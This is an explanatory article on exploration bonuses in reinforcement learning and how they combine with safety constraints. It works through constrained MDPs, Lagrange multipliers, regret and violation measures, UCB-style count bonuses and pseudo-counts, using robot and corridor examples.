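# Exploration bonuses in reinforcement learning and how they can be combined with safety constraints

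## Reinforcement learning, exploration and constraints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Researchers have used it to train programs that play Go better than any human and to control complex robots. An exploration bonus is extra reward that the learning algorithm adds to the task's own reward when the agent visits states or tries actions it knows little about. The bonus helps the agent find rewards far from its starting point. It also steers the agent into places that nobody has checked for danger, so researchers look for ways to combine bonuses with limits on the harm an agent may do while it learns.

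Suppose a robot has to cross a room to reach its charging dock. Its *state* is its position on the tiled floor. An *action* is a move of one tile in one of four directions. Each move takes the robot to a new state and earns it a *task reward*, r. The designers give 15 points for reaching the dock and take off half a point for every step. An *episode* is one attempt, from the starting tile until the robot reaches the dock or runs out of time. The robot's *policy*, π, is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state, possibly at random. The *value* of a state under a policy is the total reward the robot can expect from that state to the end of the episode.

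R(π) is the value of the starting tile, so it scores a whole policy with one number. A ten-step route that runs close to a glass cabinet scores 10, and an eighteen-step route around the furniture scores 6. The problem is a *Markov decision process* if what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

### Why an agent has to explore

At first the robot has no map. If it finds the eighteen-step route and keeps repeating it, it collects 6 points an episode and never learns that 10 were available. But if it keeps trying other tiles, it gives up points it could have had. In *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues count this trade-off between exploration and exploitation (using what the agent already knows) among the field's central open problems. They start from Sebastian Thrun's 1992 division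 between undirected and directed exploration.

In undirected exploration, the robot occasionally takes a random action, regardless of what it has tried before. This can be enough in a small world, and Amin and colleagues cite a 1990 result by Mozer and Bachrach that shows this, but it scales badly. A robot that picks each of its four moves with equal probability will follow a given ten-step route without error about once in a million attempts, since 4¹⁰ is 1,048,576. Directed exploration uses a record of past experience to send the agent towards states and actions it has seldom tried. One way to do this is to add an exploration bonus to the task reward and shrink the bonus as the visit count grows.

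Either kind of exploration can do damage. Amin and colleagues point out that an agent that explores at random may repeat the same unsafe action many times. This matters most for physical robots. OpenAI's announcement of *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of test environments for safe exploration, gives the example of a factory robot arm that begins its training by flailing and could hit a nearby worker. A barrier around the arm would prevent this, but barriers will not always be possible for systems that operate under a wider range of conditions. The safety limit then has to be part of the learning problem.

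### A budget for cost

In the example the danger is the glass cabinet. Say that the robot hits it in one crossing out of five on the short route and never on the long one, and that it reaches the dock either way. The designers can express the danger as a second signal, the *cost* c, which equals 1 on a step where the robot hits the cabinet and 0 otherwise. C(π) is the expected total cost of an episode: 0.2 for the short route and 0 for the long one. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) is then the problem

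maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where the *safety budget* d is the highest expected total cost a policy may have. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit the framework to Eitan Altman's work of 1999 and call it the prevalent one in safe reinforcement learning. For a small environment with known rules the solution is routine. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of how often the policy takes each action in each state, so the CMDP becomes a linear program. The hard case is the one where the agent has to learn the rules as it goes.

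A simpler idea is to drop the constraint and subtract a fixed penalty λ from the reward for every collision. The short route is then worth 10 − 0.2λ and the long route still 6, and the two tie at λ = 20. Compare this with a budget of d = 0.05, or one collision in twenty episodes:

| Rule | Best policy | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty below 20 | Always the short route | 10 | 0.20 |
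| Penalty above 20 | Always the long route | 6 | 0 |
| Budget of 0.05 | The short route with probability ¼, otherwise the long one | 7 | 0.05 |

No penalty makes the policy in the last row the only optimal one. At a penalty of exactly 20, it ties with the other two policies and with every other mixture of them, including mixtures that break the budget. In the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), Csaba Szepesvári argued more generally that with a single fixed reward, some deterministic policy is always optimal, whereas the optimal policy in a CMDP may have to randomise. He also conceded that, in practice, random decisions are hard to justify to the people they affect.

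The penalty's second weakness is that its effect depends on the size of the other reward terms, which matters more once exploration bonuses are added. Doubling the task reward raises the penalty at which the two routes tie from 20 to 40, so a penalty of 30 no longer keeps the robot away from the cabinet. Adding an exploration bonus worth 3 points on the short route instead raises the tie to 35, with the same result. The budget of 0.05 means one collision in twenty episodes in all these cases.

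Experiments support this. In the simulated Ant-Circle task in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), agents trained with a penalty of 1 earned reward but incurred massive cost, while those trained with a penalty of 5 avoided the cost but never learned to earn reward. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) tested eight non-zero penalty weights from 0.01 to 1 in its lava-avoidance experiments. When the algorithm included the penalty directly in the reward, even a weight of 0.01 brought visits to the lava close to their minimum. Combining the signals later in the computation gave more gradual control. A penalty that suits an agent early in training may also be unsuitable later, because the agent earns more as it learns. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) describes how a large penalty can teach an agent early in training to avoid cost and ignore the task, after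 which it gets stuck.

Each attempt to find the right penalty by trial and error takes a full training run. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example from outside reinforcement learning in which a neural network had to work without half of its parameters, and the search took seven runs. They accept that a penalty may be the better tool for soft preferences that people are willing to trade against performance. They object to penalties for requirements that are supposed to be non-negotiable, because lowering a penalty relaxes the requirement and can pass for routine tuning.

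### The multiplier as a price

A *Lagrange multiplier* is a penalty that the algorithm adjusts during training. The agent maximises

R(π) − λ (C(π) − d),

and after each round the algorithm updates the multiplier by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + α (C(π) − d)),

where α is a step size. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret λ as the price of violating the constraint. The price rises while the expected cost exceeds the budget and falls while the agent stays below it. OpenAI describes the same mechanism with a self-driving car that pays a fine for each collision: the designers choose an acceptable collision rate, and the fine goes up until the car meets it. A fixed penalty is the special case α = 0, as Ramirez and colleagues note.

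In the room example, suppose that α = 60, that λ starts at 0 and, for simplicity, that the algorithm can measure C(π) exactly. The robot first takes the short route, which exceeds the budget by 0.15, so λ rises by 9 per episode. After three episodes λ reaches 27 and the robot switches to the long route. The cost is now 0.05 under budget, so λ falls by 3 per episode. When λ reaches 18, the robot takes the short route again, which raises λ back to 27. This cycle repeats, with the robot taking the short route once in every four episodes. Its average reward over the cycle is 7 and its average cost is 0.05, which is exactly the constrained optimum. However, no single episode uses the optimal policy, because the short route's cost is four times the budget and the long route is more cautious than necessary.

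Larger systems can oscillate too. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated walker to move forward while keeping its height under a limit. Learning looked smooth when averaged over several training runs, but within a single run the walker alternated between walking normally, which exceeded the limit, and lying on the ground. The standard theory for such methods guarantees only that the average over training converges to the optimum, so the latest policy when training stops may be at either extreme. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that with their modified update rule, also called ReLOAD, the latest policy converges as well.

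### Regret and constraint violation

Two running totals measure how well an agent does while it learns. Let πₖ be the policy it uses in episode k, and π* the best policy that meets the budget. Over K episodes,

Regret(K) = Σₖ (R(π*) − R(πₖ))

Violation(K) = max(0, Σₖ (C(πₖ) − d)).

Regret is the reward lost by learning instead of following π* from the start. Constraint violation is the total amount by which the policies used during learning exceed the safety budget. Theorists usually try to show that both grow more slowly than the number of episodes K, often in proportion to √K. At that rate, a hundred times as many episodes produce only ten times as much total violation, so the average violation per episode shrinks towards zero.

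These totals have a loophole. Over 100 episodes of the robot's four-episode cycle, 25 episodes exceed the budget by 0.15 and 75 stay under it by 0.05, so the sum is zero and so is the violation. Regret is zero as well, because an unsafe episode earns 3 points more than the best permitted policy and makes up for three cautious ones. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, call this "error cancellations" and also use a stricter measure, which adds up only the excesses:

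Strong violation(K) = Σₖ max(0, C(πₖ) − d).

For the robot, this comes to 25 × 0.15 = 3.75. Efroni and colleagues proved √K bounds on strong violation for algorithms that solve the full constrained problem again in each episode. For algorithms that adjust a multiplier, they could bound only the sum in which safe episodes cancel out violations, and they left the stronger guarantee as an open question. Later researchers have proved such guarantees for some multiplier methods.

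### Three demands on safety

People who ask for a "safe" learning agent may mean quite different things.

A method is **safe after training** if its finished policy meets the budget d, even if the agent exceeded it during training. This is reasonable for a robot that learns in a simulator, where breaking a cabinet does no harm. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) distinguish a relaxed version, in which the final policy may exceed d by a small ε, from a strict one, in which it may not exceed d. They show that the relaxed version takes about as many training episodes as learning with no constraint. For the strict version, their bound on the number of episodes grows as 1/ζ², where ζ is the widest margin by which any policy can stay under the budget.

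**Safe on average during training.** This standard also counts the cost incurred during training, but a safe episode can offset an unsafe one. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommend reporting the average cost over the whole of training alongside the reward and cost of the final policy. An average suits small, repairable harms but is a poor measure of others. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, mention automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches may do irreversible harm. Their algorithm begins with a tighter cost limit than the real one and loosens it as its estimates improve. Strong violation, which adds up breaches without letting safe episodes offset them, then stays nearly constant however long training lasts. But the algorithm learns more slowly.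 Its bound on regret, likewise counted without offsets, grows as K to the power 5/6, whereas methods that let strong violation grow as √K also achieve √K regret.

**Safety in every training episode** requires every policy πₖ the agent runs to satisfy C(πₖ) ≤ d, with a high probability that the designers fix in advance. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) showed that an agent can achieve this and still keep regret near √K if it starts with a baseline policy already known to be safe.

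Even the last requirement limits only the expected cost, so a robot that keeps to d = 0.05 in every episode will still hit the cabinet about once in twenty crossings. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe stricter constraints, which require the total cost of a run, or the cost of each step, to stay within its limit with probability 1. The robot could take only the long route if its total cost had to stay below 1 with certainty. The step-wise measure in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) is between the two in strictness. It adds up the excess in expected cost at each step, so low cost at one step cannot offset high cost at another.

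To meet any of these demands while it learns in an unknown environment, the agent must estimate C(π) from experience. After ten passes by the cabinet without a collision, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the collision rate is still 26 percent. It takes 59 collision-free passes to bring that limit below 5 percent, and before the first pass the agent has no data to rule out any rate. An exploration bonus is largest for the states and actions with the fewest visits, so it sends the agent where its estimates of danger are least reliable.

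## Bonuses from visit counts

Count-based bonuses come from a standard inequality that bounds the likely error of an average, which shrinks as the number of samples grows. The agent counts how often it has tried each action, uses the count to calculate how far its estimate of the action's value could plausibly be from the truth, and adds this margin to the estimate.

### From a confidence interval to a bonus

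The simplest setting has no states at all. A *multi-armed bandit* is a row of slot machines, each of which pays a random reward between 0 and 1 with an unknown average. The agent plays one machine per round and wants to collect as much as it can. Suppose it has played a machine n times and the payouts average x̄. The Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality limits the probability that the machine's true average μ exceeds x̄ by w or more:

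P(μ ≥ x̄ + w) ≤ exp(−2nw²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerable error probability p and solving for w gives

w = √(ln(1/p) / 2n).

The true average is therefore below x̄ + w with probability at least 1 − p. The margin w is the width of a one-sided confidence interval. It shrinks as 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of plays halves it. For p = 5 percent, w is 0.39 after 10 plays, 0.19 after 40 and 0.04 after 1,000.

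An agent that always plays the machine with the highest average can get stuck on a worse machine, because it may abandon the best one after a single unlucky play. Ranking the machines by x̄ + w, the average plus its margin, avoids this because a neglected machine keeps a wide margin, which raises its rank. This approach is called optimism because the agent acts on the most favourable estimate that is still consistent with the data.

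Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, turned the idea into a rule called UCB1, for "upper confidence bound". The agent plays every machine once and from then on picks the machine j with the highest

x̄ⱼ + √(2 ln t / nⱼ),

where t is the number of rounds so far and nⱼ the number of plays of machine j. The bonus is the margin w with p = 1/t⁴. Because ln t keeps growing, the bonus of an unplayed machine slowly rises, and the agent never gives up on a machine for good.

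Suppose that after 100 rounds the agent has played machine A 90 times with an average reward of 0.6, and machine B 10 times with an average of 0.4. A's bonus is 0.32, so its score is 0.92. B's bonus is 0.96, so its score is 1.36, and the agent plays B even though its average is lower. If B's average stays at 0.4, the agent plays it 25 more times before returning to A.

UCB1's regret depends on how often it picks worse machines. Let Δ be the gap between the true average payout of the best machine and that of some worse machine. In round t, UCB1 picks the worse one only if the best machine's payouts have been unusually low, the worse machine's payouts have been unusually high, or the worse machine's bonus is still more than Δ/2. For any given number of plays, each of the first two events has a probability of at most 1/t⁴, and together they add only a constant to the expected number of plays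 of the worse machine over the whole run. The bonus drops below Δ/2 after 8 ln t / Δ² plays of that machine. With a gap of 0.2, that allows about 1,840 plays of the worse machine in the first 10,000 rounds and about 2,760 in the first million. Regret therefore grows logarithmically, and Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that no strategy can do better than logarithmic growth in general.

In experiments with up to ten slot machines, Auer and colleagues found that a rule that tried a random machine with a probability falling as 1/t did best in almost every test, provided that they tuned it to the problem. With a poor setting, its performance fell off quickly. A version of UCB1 that adjusts the bonus to the observed variance came close to the tuned rule without such tuning, although they could not prove a regret bound for it. The main argument for a bonus on slot machines is therefore that it needs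 no tuning. The argument for a bonus is much stronger when the agent has to take many steps to reach what it needs to learn about.

### When actions lead somewhere

Playing a slot machine leaves the agent where it was. When a robot moves, the value of the move depends on where it ends up, so the agent has to estimate both the rewards and the rules by which states follow one another. For each state s and action a it keeps a visit count n(s,a), the average reward r̂(s,a), and P̂(s′|s,a), the fraction of tries that led to the next state s′. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, gave an algorithm called MBIE-EB (the last two letters stand for "exploration bonus") that solves the equations

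Q(s,a) = r̂(s,a) + β/√n(s,a) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s,a) maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′),

where the sum runs over the next states s′. Q(s,a) is an optimistic estimate of all the reward that follows from taking action a in state s, and the agent always takes the action with the highest Q. The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With rewards of at most 1 per step, the discounted total can never exceed 1/(1 − γ), and the algorithm gives this maximum to any action that the agent has never tried.

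The constant β sets the size of the bonus. Strehl and Littman prove their guarantee for

β = (1/(1 − γ)) · √(ln(2SAm/δ) / 2),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, δ is the permitted probability of failure, and m is the number of tries after which the algorithm stops updating its estimates for an action. This is the margin w again, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ) because the uncertain quantity is now a whole future's worth of reward. The limit m is there mostly for the proof. In their experiments, a very large m or none at all worked better.

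An earlier version, plain MBIE, kept separate confidence intervals for the rewards and transition probabilities and searched them for the most favourable combination. With the simpler bonus, the agent only has to solve an ordinary planning problem with inflated rewards. Strehl and Littman suspected that it would learn slightly more slowly this way but need less computation. *Incremental Model-based Learners With Formal Learning-Time Guarantees* (2012) presents an algorithm that reduces computation further by updating only one state-action pair per step instead of solving all the equations again.

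The Q-values of the next states, on the right-hand side of the equation, contain bonuses of their own, so an untried action three rooms away raises the value of going through the door that leads towards it. Planning had carried bonuses backwards like this long before MBIE-EB. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton gave a system called Dyna-Q+ a bonus proportional to √τ, where τ is the number of steps since the agent last tried the action in that state. The bonus grows until the agent tries the action again, then returns to zero, which suits an environment that changes. In one experiment, Sutton let three systems learn a long path through a maze and opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps. Only Dyna-Q+ found it. However, Dyna-Q+ never stops exploring, so in a maze that stays the same it eventually earns less reward than the same system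 without the bonus.

### A corridor of twenty steps

In this example, the robot is in a corridor of 20 tiles with two buttons on each tile. One button opens the door to the next tile, and the other ends the episode and returns the robot to the start. The correct button differs from tile to tile but stays the same from one episode to the next. Pressing the correct button on the last tile earns 10 points, and no other action earns any.

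A robot that presses buttons at random gets through once in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 attempts on average, even though there are only 40 combinations of tile and button to learn about. Researchers call such problems combination locks. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) explains why adding occasional random actions to an otherwise greedy agent does no better than pressing at random. Until the agent has completed the correct sequence, every reward it has seen is zero, so all its estimates stay at zero and it has no basis for preferring one action to another.

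The robot now uses the MBIE-EB rule, with β = 1 and γ = 1 to keep the numbers small. Discounting is unnecessary because every episode ends. Untried buttons have a value of 10, the maximum total reward in an episode.

In the first episode all 40 values are 10, so the robot has to guess. Suppose it presses the wrong button on tile 1. That button now has an average reward of 0, a bonus of 1 and a future value of 0, for a total value of 1. In the second episode the robot presses the other button, because its value is still 10, and reaches tile 2. Suppose it guesses correctly there and wrongly on tile 3.

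Before the third episode, the algorithm works backwards from tile 3:

- **Tile 3.** The failed button is worth 1 and the untried one 10, so the tile is worth 10.
- **Tile 2.** The correct button has a bonus of 1 and leads to a tile worth 10, so it is worth 11. The other button is untried and worth 10.
- **Tile 1.** The correct button has a bonus of 1 and leads to a tile worth 11, so it is worth 12, against 1 for the failed button.

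The robot walks straight to tile 3 and presses the untried button there. Suppose that it then guesses wrongly on tile 4 and, in the fourth episode, correctly on tile 5 and wrongly on tile 6. The numbers for tile 1 develop as follows:

| Episode | Earlier presses of the correct button | Its bonus | Its value | Value of the wrong button | Farthest tile reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | untried | 10 | 10 | 1 |
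| 2 | 0 | untried | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 12.00 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.71 | 12.41 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.58 | 13.86 | 1 | at least 7 |

The bonus for the correct button on tile 1 falls with every press, while the button's estimated value rises. The robot now presses it to reach the little-tried buttons further along. The estimate is also too high, since the total reward in an episode cannot exceed 10. This error shrinks with repetition. After 400 successful crossings, each of the 20 bonuses along the route is at most 0.05, so the estimate is at most 11.

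On every tile, a button that has failed once is worth 1 and the way forward is worth at least 10, so the robot never presses the same wrong button twice. Each failed episode rules out one of the 20 wrong buttons, so the robot reaches the prize by the 21st episode at the latest, and on average after 10 failures. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) makes a similar comparison for a chest at the end of N choices, which may hold treasure or a bomb. Random actions need 2ᴺ episodes on average to find out which, and the fastest possible learner needs (N + 1)/2. The paper uses the term "deep exploration" for choosing actions partly by how well they position the agent to learn later.

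Counting alone would not achieve this. If the robot had the same counts but considered only the bonus on its current tile, it would alternate between the two buttons on tile 1, because it would compare 1/√n for each and press the one it had pressed less. Half of its episodes would reach tile 2, a quarter would reach tile 3, and about one in a million would reach the prize.

Combination locks remain a standard test. *ReversedQ* (2026) uses a harder version with two locks, one ending in a reward of 0.25 and the other in 1. An agent that opens the 0.25 lock first has to keep exploring even though it has already found a reward.

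### UCBVI and the size of the bonus

The choice β = 1 was convenient for the corridor, where a single press is enough to learn what a button does. In general the bonus has to cover bad luck as well. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how large it must be when every episode lasts H steps and each step pays between 0 and 1. Their algorithm is called UCBVI, for "upper confidence bound value iteration". It starts from the last step and works backwards, computing for each step h

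Qₕ(s,a) = min(H, r(s,a) + b(s,a) + Σ P̂(s′|s,a) Vₕ₊₁(s′)),

where Vₕ(s) is the highest Qₕ(s,a) over all actions. The cap at H removes impossible values, since H steps cannot pay more than H points. The algorithm also never lets an estimate rise from one episode to the next. The simpler of the two bonuses that Azar and colleagues analyse is

b(s,a) = 7HL / √n(s,a), with L = ln(5SAT/δ),

where T = HK is the total number of steps in K episodes.

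This bonus is very large. In the corridor, with a million episodes, a failure probability of 5 percent and the prize scaled down to 1 point, L is about 25, and the bonus on a button stays above the cap of 20 until the robot has pressed it about 31,000 times. Until then, a button that has failed every time looks as good as one the robot has never pressed. With 20 wrong buttons, the robot could fail about 620,000 times before finding the prize, which is not much better than pressing at random.

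Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI*, reworked the proof and found that a bonus of 2HL/√n is enough, with a slightly larger L. That cuts the 31,000 presses to about 3,200. They also tightened the second bonus of Azar and colleagues, described below, and tested the result in RiverSwim, a standard exploration problem in which a swimmer must swim against a current. Reducing the main part of the bonus by a factor of √2 cut total regret by a factor of 1.87. Theorists usually ignore such constants when comparing methods, but they can determine whether a method is usable in practice.

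The second bonus uses the variance of the next state's estimated value where the simpler one uses the worst case, H. Its main term is

√(8L · Var / n(s,a)).

In the corridor each button always leads to the same place, so the variance is zero and only smaller correction terms remain. In general the change reduces the regret bound from the order of H√(SAT) to √(HSAT), ignoring logarithms. No algorithm can improve on that order in the worst case. But the bound of Azar and colleagues reaches it only when T is at least H³S³A, which for the corridor means 128 million steps, or 6.4 million episodes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) removed this minimum in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*. For a setting where the rules may differ from one step of the episode to the next, they proved a regret bound of order √(SAH³K) that holds for any number of episodes and matches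 the best possible. But their algorithm has larger constants. When Drago and colleagues tested it in RiverSwim, its regret had not begun to level off by the end, while UCBVI's clearly had.

### Why regret grows as the square root of the number of episodes

Now suppose the doors in the corridor sometimes jam, so even a correct button can fail. The robot then needs many presses to tell the buttons apart, and it will repeat some mistakes. The proof for UCBVI bounds the total reward lost to these mistakes.

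Let Vₖ be the optimistic value that the algorithm computes for the starting state before episode k. If the bonuses are wide enough to cover the estimation errors, Vₖ is at least R(π*), the value of the best policy. The agent then follows the policy πₖ that achieves Vₖ in its optimistic model, and in reality this policy earns R(πₖ) on average. The regret of the episode therefore satisfies

R(π*) − R(πₖ) ≤ Vₖ − R(πₖ).

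The right-hand side is the gap between the model's predicted return for the policy and the policy's actual return. If the gap is small, the policy is close to optimal. If it is large, the policy must lead through states and actions with large bonuses, which the agent has rarely tried, and visiting them improves the estimates that were wrong.

Strehl and Littman use the same division for MBIE-EB. They call a state-action pair "known" once the agent has tried that action in that state m times. At any moment, the agent's policy is either nearly optimal or has a fair chance of soon reaching an unknown pair. There are only S × A pairs, and each becomes known after m tries, so the second case can occur only a limited number of times.

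What remains is to add up the bonuses. Azar and colleagues show that the estimation errors are of the same order as the bonuses, so the total regret is at most a constant times the sum of the bonuses that the agent passes, plus smaller terms. An action that the agent takes N times in some state contributes

1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√N ≤ 2√N,

multiplied by the constant in the bonus. For 100 visits the sum is 18.6 and the bound is 20. For 10,000 visits the sum is 198.5 and the bound is 200. The total over all pairs is largest when the agent spreads its T steps evenly among them, which gives at most 2√(SAT). With the corridor's 40 pairs and 20 steps per episode, this is 566 after 100 episodes and 5,657 after 10,000. The average per episode falls from 5.7 to 0.57.

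*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, reports a theorem by Kolter and Ng that for any bonus that shrinks as 1/nᵖ with p above ½, there is some decision problem in which the agent has more than a 15 percent chance of failing to find a near-optimal policy. The random error in an average shrinks only as 1/√n, so a bonus that shrinks faster eventually becomes too small to make up for an unlucky start, and the agent may permanently abandon a good action. Kolter and Ng did propose a bonus that shrinks roughly as 1/n, but they measured its success against an agent that makes the best use of its prior beliefs, which is an easier standard than the optimal policy.

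### What the proofs assume

These algorithms require a small environment because they keep a separate count for every action in every state, and all of these bounds depend on the numbers of states and actions, S and A. A robot with a camera almost never receives the same image twice, so nearly all of its counts would be zero or one. It needs a substitute such as a pseudo-count.

Even in small environments the guarantees can be very loose. Strehl and Littman bound the number of steps on which the agent's policy is more than ε worse than optimal. Without constants and logarithms, the bound is S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶). For the corridor, with γ = 0.95, ε = 0.1 and the prize again scaled to 1, this is about 5 × 10¹³ steps, whereas random pressing reaches the prize in about two million. The bound compares favorably with random pressing only in longer corridors. With 100 tiles and γ = 0.99, the bound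 is 2 × 10¹⁹ steps, and random pressing would need about 10³⁰ attempts. The theorem shows that the number of suboptimal steps does not grow exponentially with the size of the problem, but it predicts learning time poorly.

The proofs also require that the agent can return and try again under the same rules. In UCBVI, the robot returns to the start after each episode, whatever it has done. MBIE-EB has no such reset, so Strehl and Littman compare the agent with the best policy from its current state. In their example, the first action leads permanently to a region with either large or small rewards. An agent that ends up in the region with small rewards counts as optimal if it acts as well as possible there, so their measure leaves out the loss from irreversible mistakes.

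Regret also leaves out any harm other than lost reward. The robot learns that a button is wrong by pressing it, which happens up to 20 times in the corridor. These presses are harmless if they only send the robot back to the start, but the algorithm would make them just as readily if they broke something. Adding a safety budget also affects the bonus, because an agent that may use only policies already shown to be safe needs a larger one to remain optimistic.

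It is uncertain how much these methods matter outside small test problems. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, Foster and Rakhlin (2023) consider the theory of exploration essentially complete for problems with one decision per round, and companies widely use the resulting algorithms for these problems. They write that for problems with many steps, it remains unclear how much deliberate exploration matters in practice and in which domains.

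## Estimating novelty when states never repeat

The bonuses in MBIE-EB and UCBVI work only when states recur, and camera images almost never do. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) shrank Atari video game frames to 42 by 42 pixels in eight shades of grey, which still leaves about 10¹⁵⁹³ possible images. When almost every count is zero, the bonuses are equally large and don't help the agent choose where to explore. Continuous states have the same problem, because a robot whose position is a real number almost never returns to exactly the same point.

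The agent needs a substitute for the count-based bonus. It should be large in unfamiliar situations and shrink as the agent meets similar ones, ideally in proportion to 1/√n after n such encounters. The methods differ mainly in how they determine whether two situations are alike.

### Counting cells instead of states

The simplest substitute merges similar states into cells and counts visits to each cell. For a robot that knows its position, a cell can be a ten-centimetre square of floor. For images, a hash function turns each picture into a short code that similar pictures usually share, and the agent counts how often each code comes up. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an overview of the field, describes how Tang and colleagues tested such hash counts on Atari games and continuous control tasks, with both simple hash functions and codes learned for the domain.

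Larger cells make learning faster but less accurate. *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (Ali Taïga, Courville and Bellemare, 2018) applies MBIE-EB to merged states. The bound on the number of poor steps grows with the square of the number of states, so merging 4,000 states into 40 cells cuts it by a factor of 10,000 for the same accuracy. But under the resulting guarantee, the policy may still fall short of the optimum by an amount that depends on how much the merged states differ, and more data does not close this gap.

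If a cell covers both sides of a thin wall, 100 visits to one side cut the bonus on the other side to a tenth of its value after a single visit, even though the agent has never been there. To draw the cells well, the designer has to know in advance which differences matter. Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023) object to hash counts for this reason in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*.

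### Pseudo-counts from a density model

A density model assigns a probability to every possible image, given the images it has seen so far. Bellemare and colleagues obtain a count from how much that probability rises when the model sees the image once more. Let ρ be the probability before the extra observation and ρ′ the probability after it. If these were simple frequencies, then

ρ = N̂ / n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1),

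where N̂ is the pseudo-count of the image and n̂ the pseudo-count of all images together. The first equation gives n̂ = N̂/ρ. Putting this into the second and solving for N̂ gives

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) uses a density model small enough to check by hand. There are four possible observations, and the model adds one to the count of each before it computes frequencies. Suppose the agent has made six observations, two of which were a 3. The model gives a 3 the probability (2 + 1)/(6 + 4) = 0.3, which rises to 4/11 after another 3. The formula yields N̂ = 3, the true count plus one. For an observation that has never occurred, the probability rises from 1/10 to 2/11 after it occurs once, which yields N̂ = 1. With a bonus of 1/√N̂, the agent would earn 0.58 for another 3 and 1 for the new observation.

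For images, probabilities are tiny, so 1 − ρ′ is almost 1 and the pseudo-count depends almost entirely on the relative rise in probability. If one more observation makes an image 50 percent more probable, its pseudo-count is about 2. If the probability rises by only 5 percent, the pseudo-count is about 20. An image the agent has never seen can therefore have a high pseudo-count if the model has already learned from similar ones.

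Bellemare and colleagues tested this in Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Their agent waited for 250,000 frames, walked up the screen for 250,000 frames, and then repeated both. The pseudo-count for reaching the top was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew roughly in proportion to the true count, even though the cars were in different places each time. By the end, the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the top 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these numbers, and the ratio between the two pseudo-counts also differed from the true ratio. To train agents to play, the team used a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a completely new image and about 0.05 when the pseudo-count reaches 1.

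The formula requires a density model that produces proper probabilities and trains on each image exactly once, in order. Seeing an image must also never make that image less probable, or the pseudo-count turns negative. Neural networks do not meet these conditions on their own. In *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) used a network called PixelCNN and gave no bonus when an image's probability fell. They also scaled down the measured rises as training went on, because a network with a constant learning rate keeps adjusting to images it has seen often. Their agent reached a higher top score than one with the original density model in 52 of 57 Atari games.

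Overestimating a pseudo-count does more harm than underestimating it, because the bonus becomes too small and exploration can fail altogether. An underestimate makes the bonus too large, so the agent explores for longer than it has to. Ali Taïga and colleagues show that a bonus twice as large as necessary quadruples the bound on the number of poor steps. Overestimates are also more dangerous when the agent uses the count to judge how well it knows the risks of a place.

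### Counting with coin flips

Lobel and colleagues found a way to estimate counts without a density model. Each time the agent visits a state, it flips a coin and records +1 or −1. The average z of n such flips tends towards zero as n grows, and the expected value of z² is exactly 1/n, because that is the variance of an average of n independent flips. A single coin gives a noisy estimate, so the agent flips several at each visit and averages the squares. Here is an example with three visits and four coins:

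| | Coin 1 | Coin 2 | Coin 3 | Coin 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit 1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Visit 2 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Visit 3 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Average | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1 | 1/3 |
| Square of the average | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1 | 1/9 |

The mean of the four squares is 1/3, which is the correct value for three visits. Other flips would have given a somewhat higher or lower mean.

When states are images, the agent trains a neural network to predict the flips from the image, because it cannot keep a separate list of flips for each state. Coin flips are unpredictable, so the network minimises its squared error by predicting the average of all the flips for an image. The agent squares the network's outputs, averages them and takes the root, which gives a bonus of about 1/√n for an image seen n times. Similar images produce similar outputs, so they share their counts. The network does not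 have to produce probabilities, and it can train on random batches of past experience.

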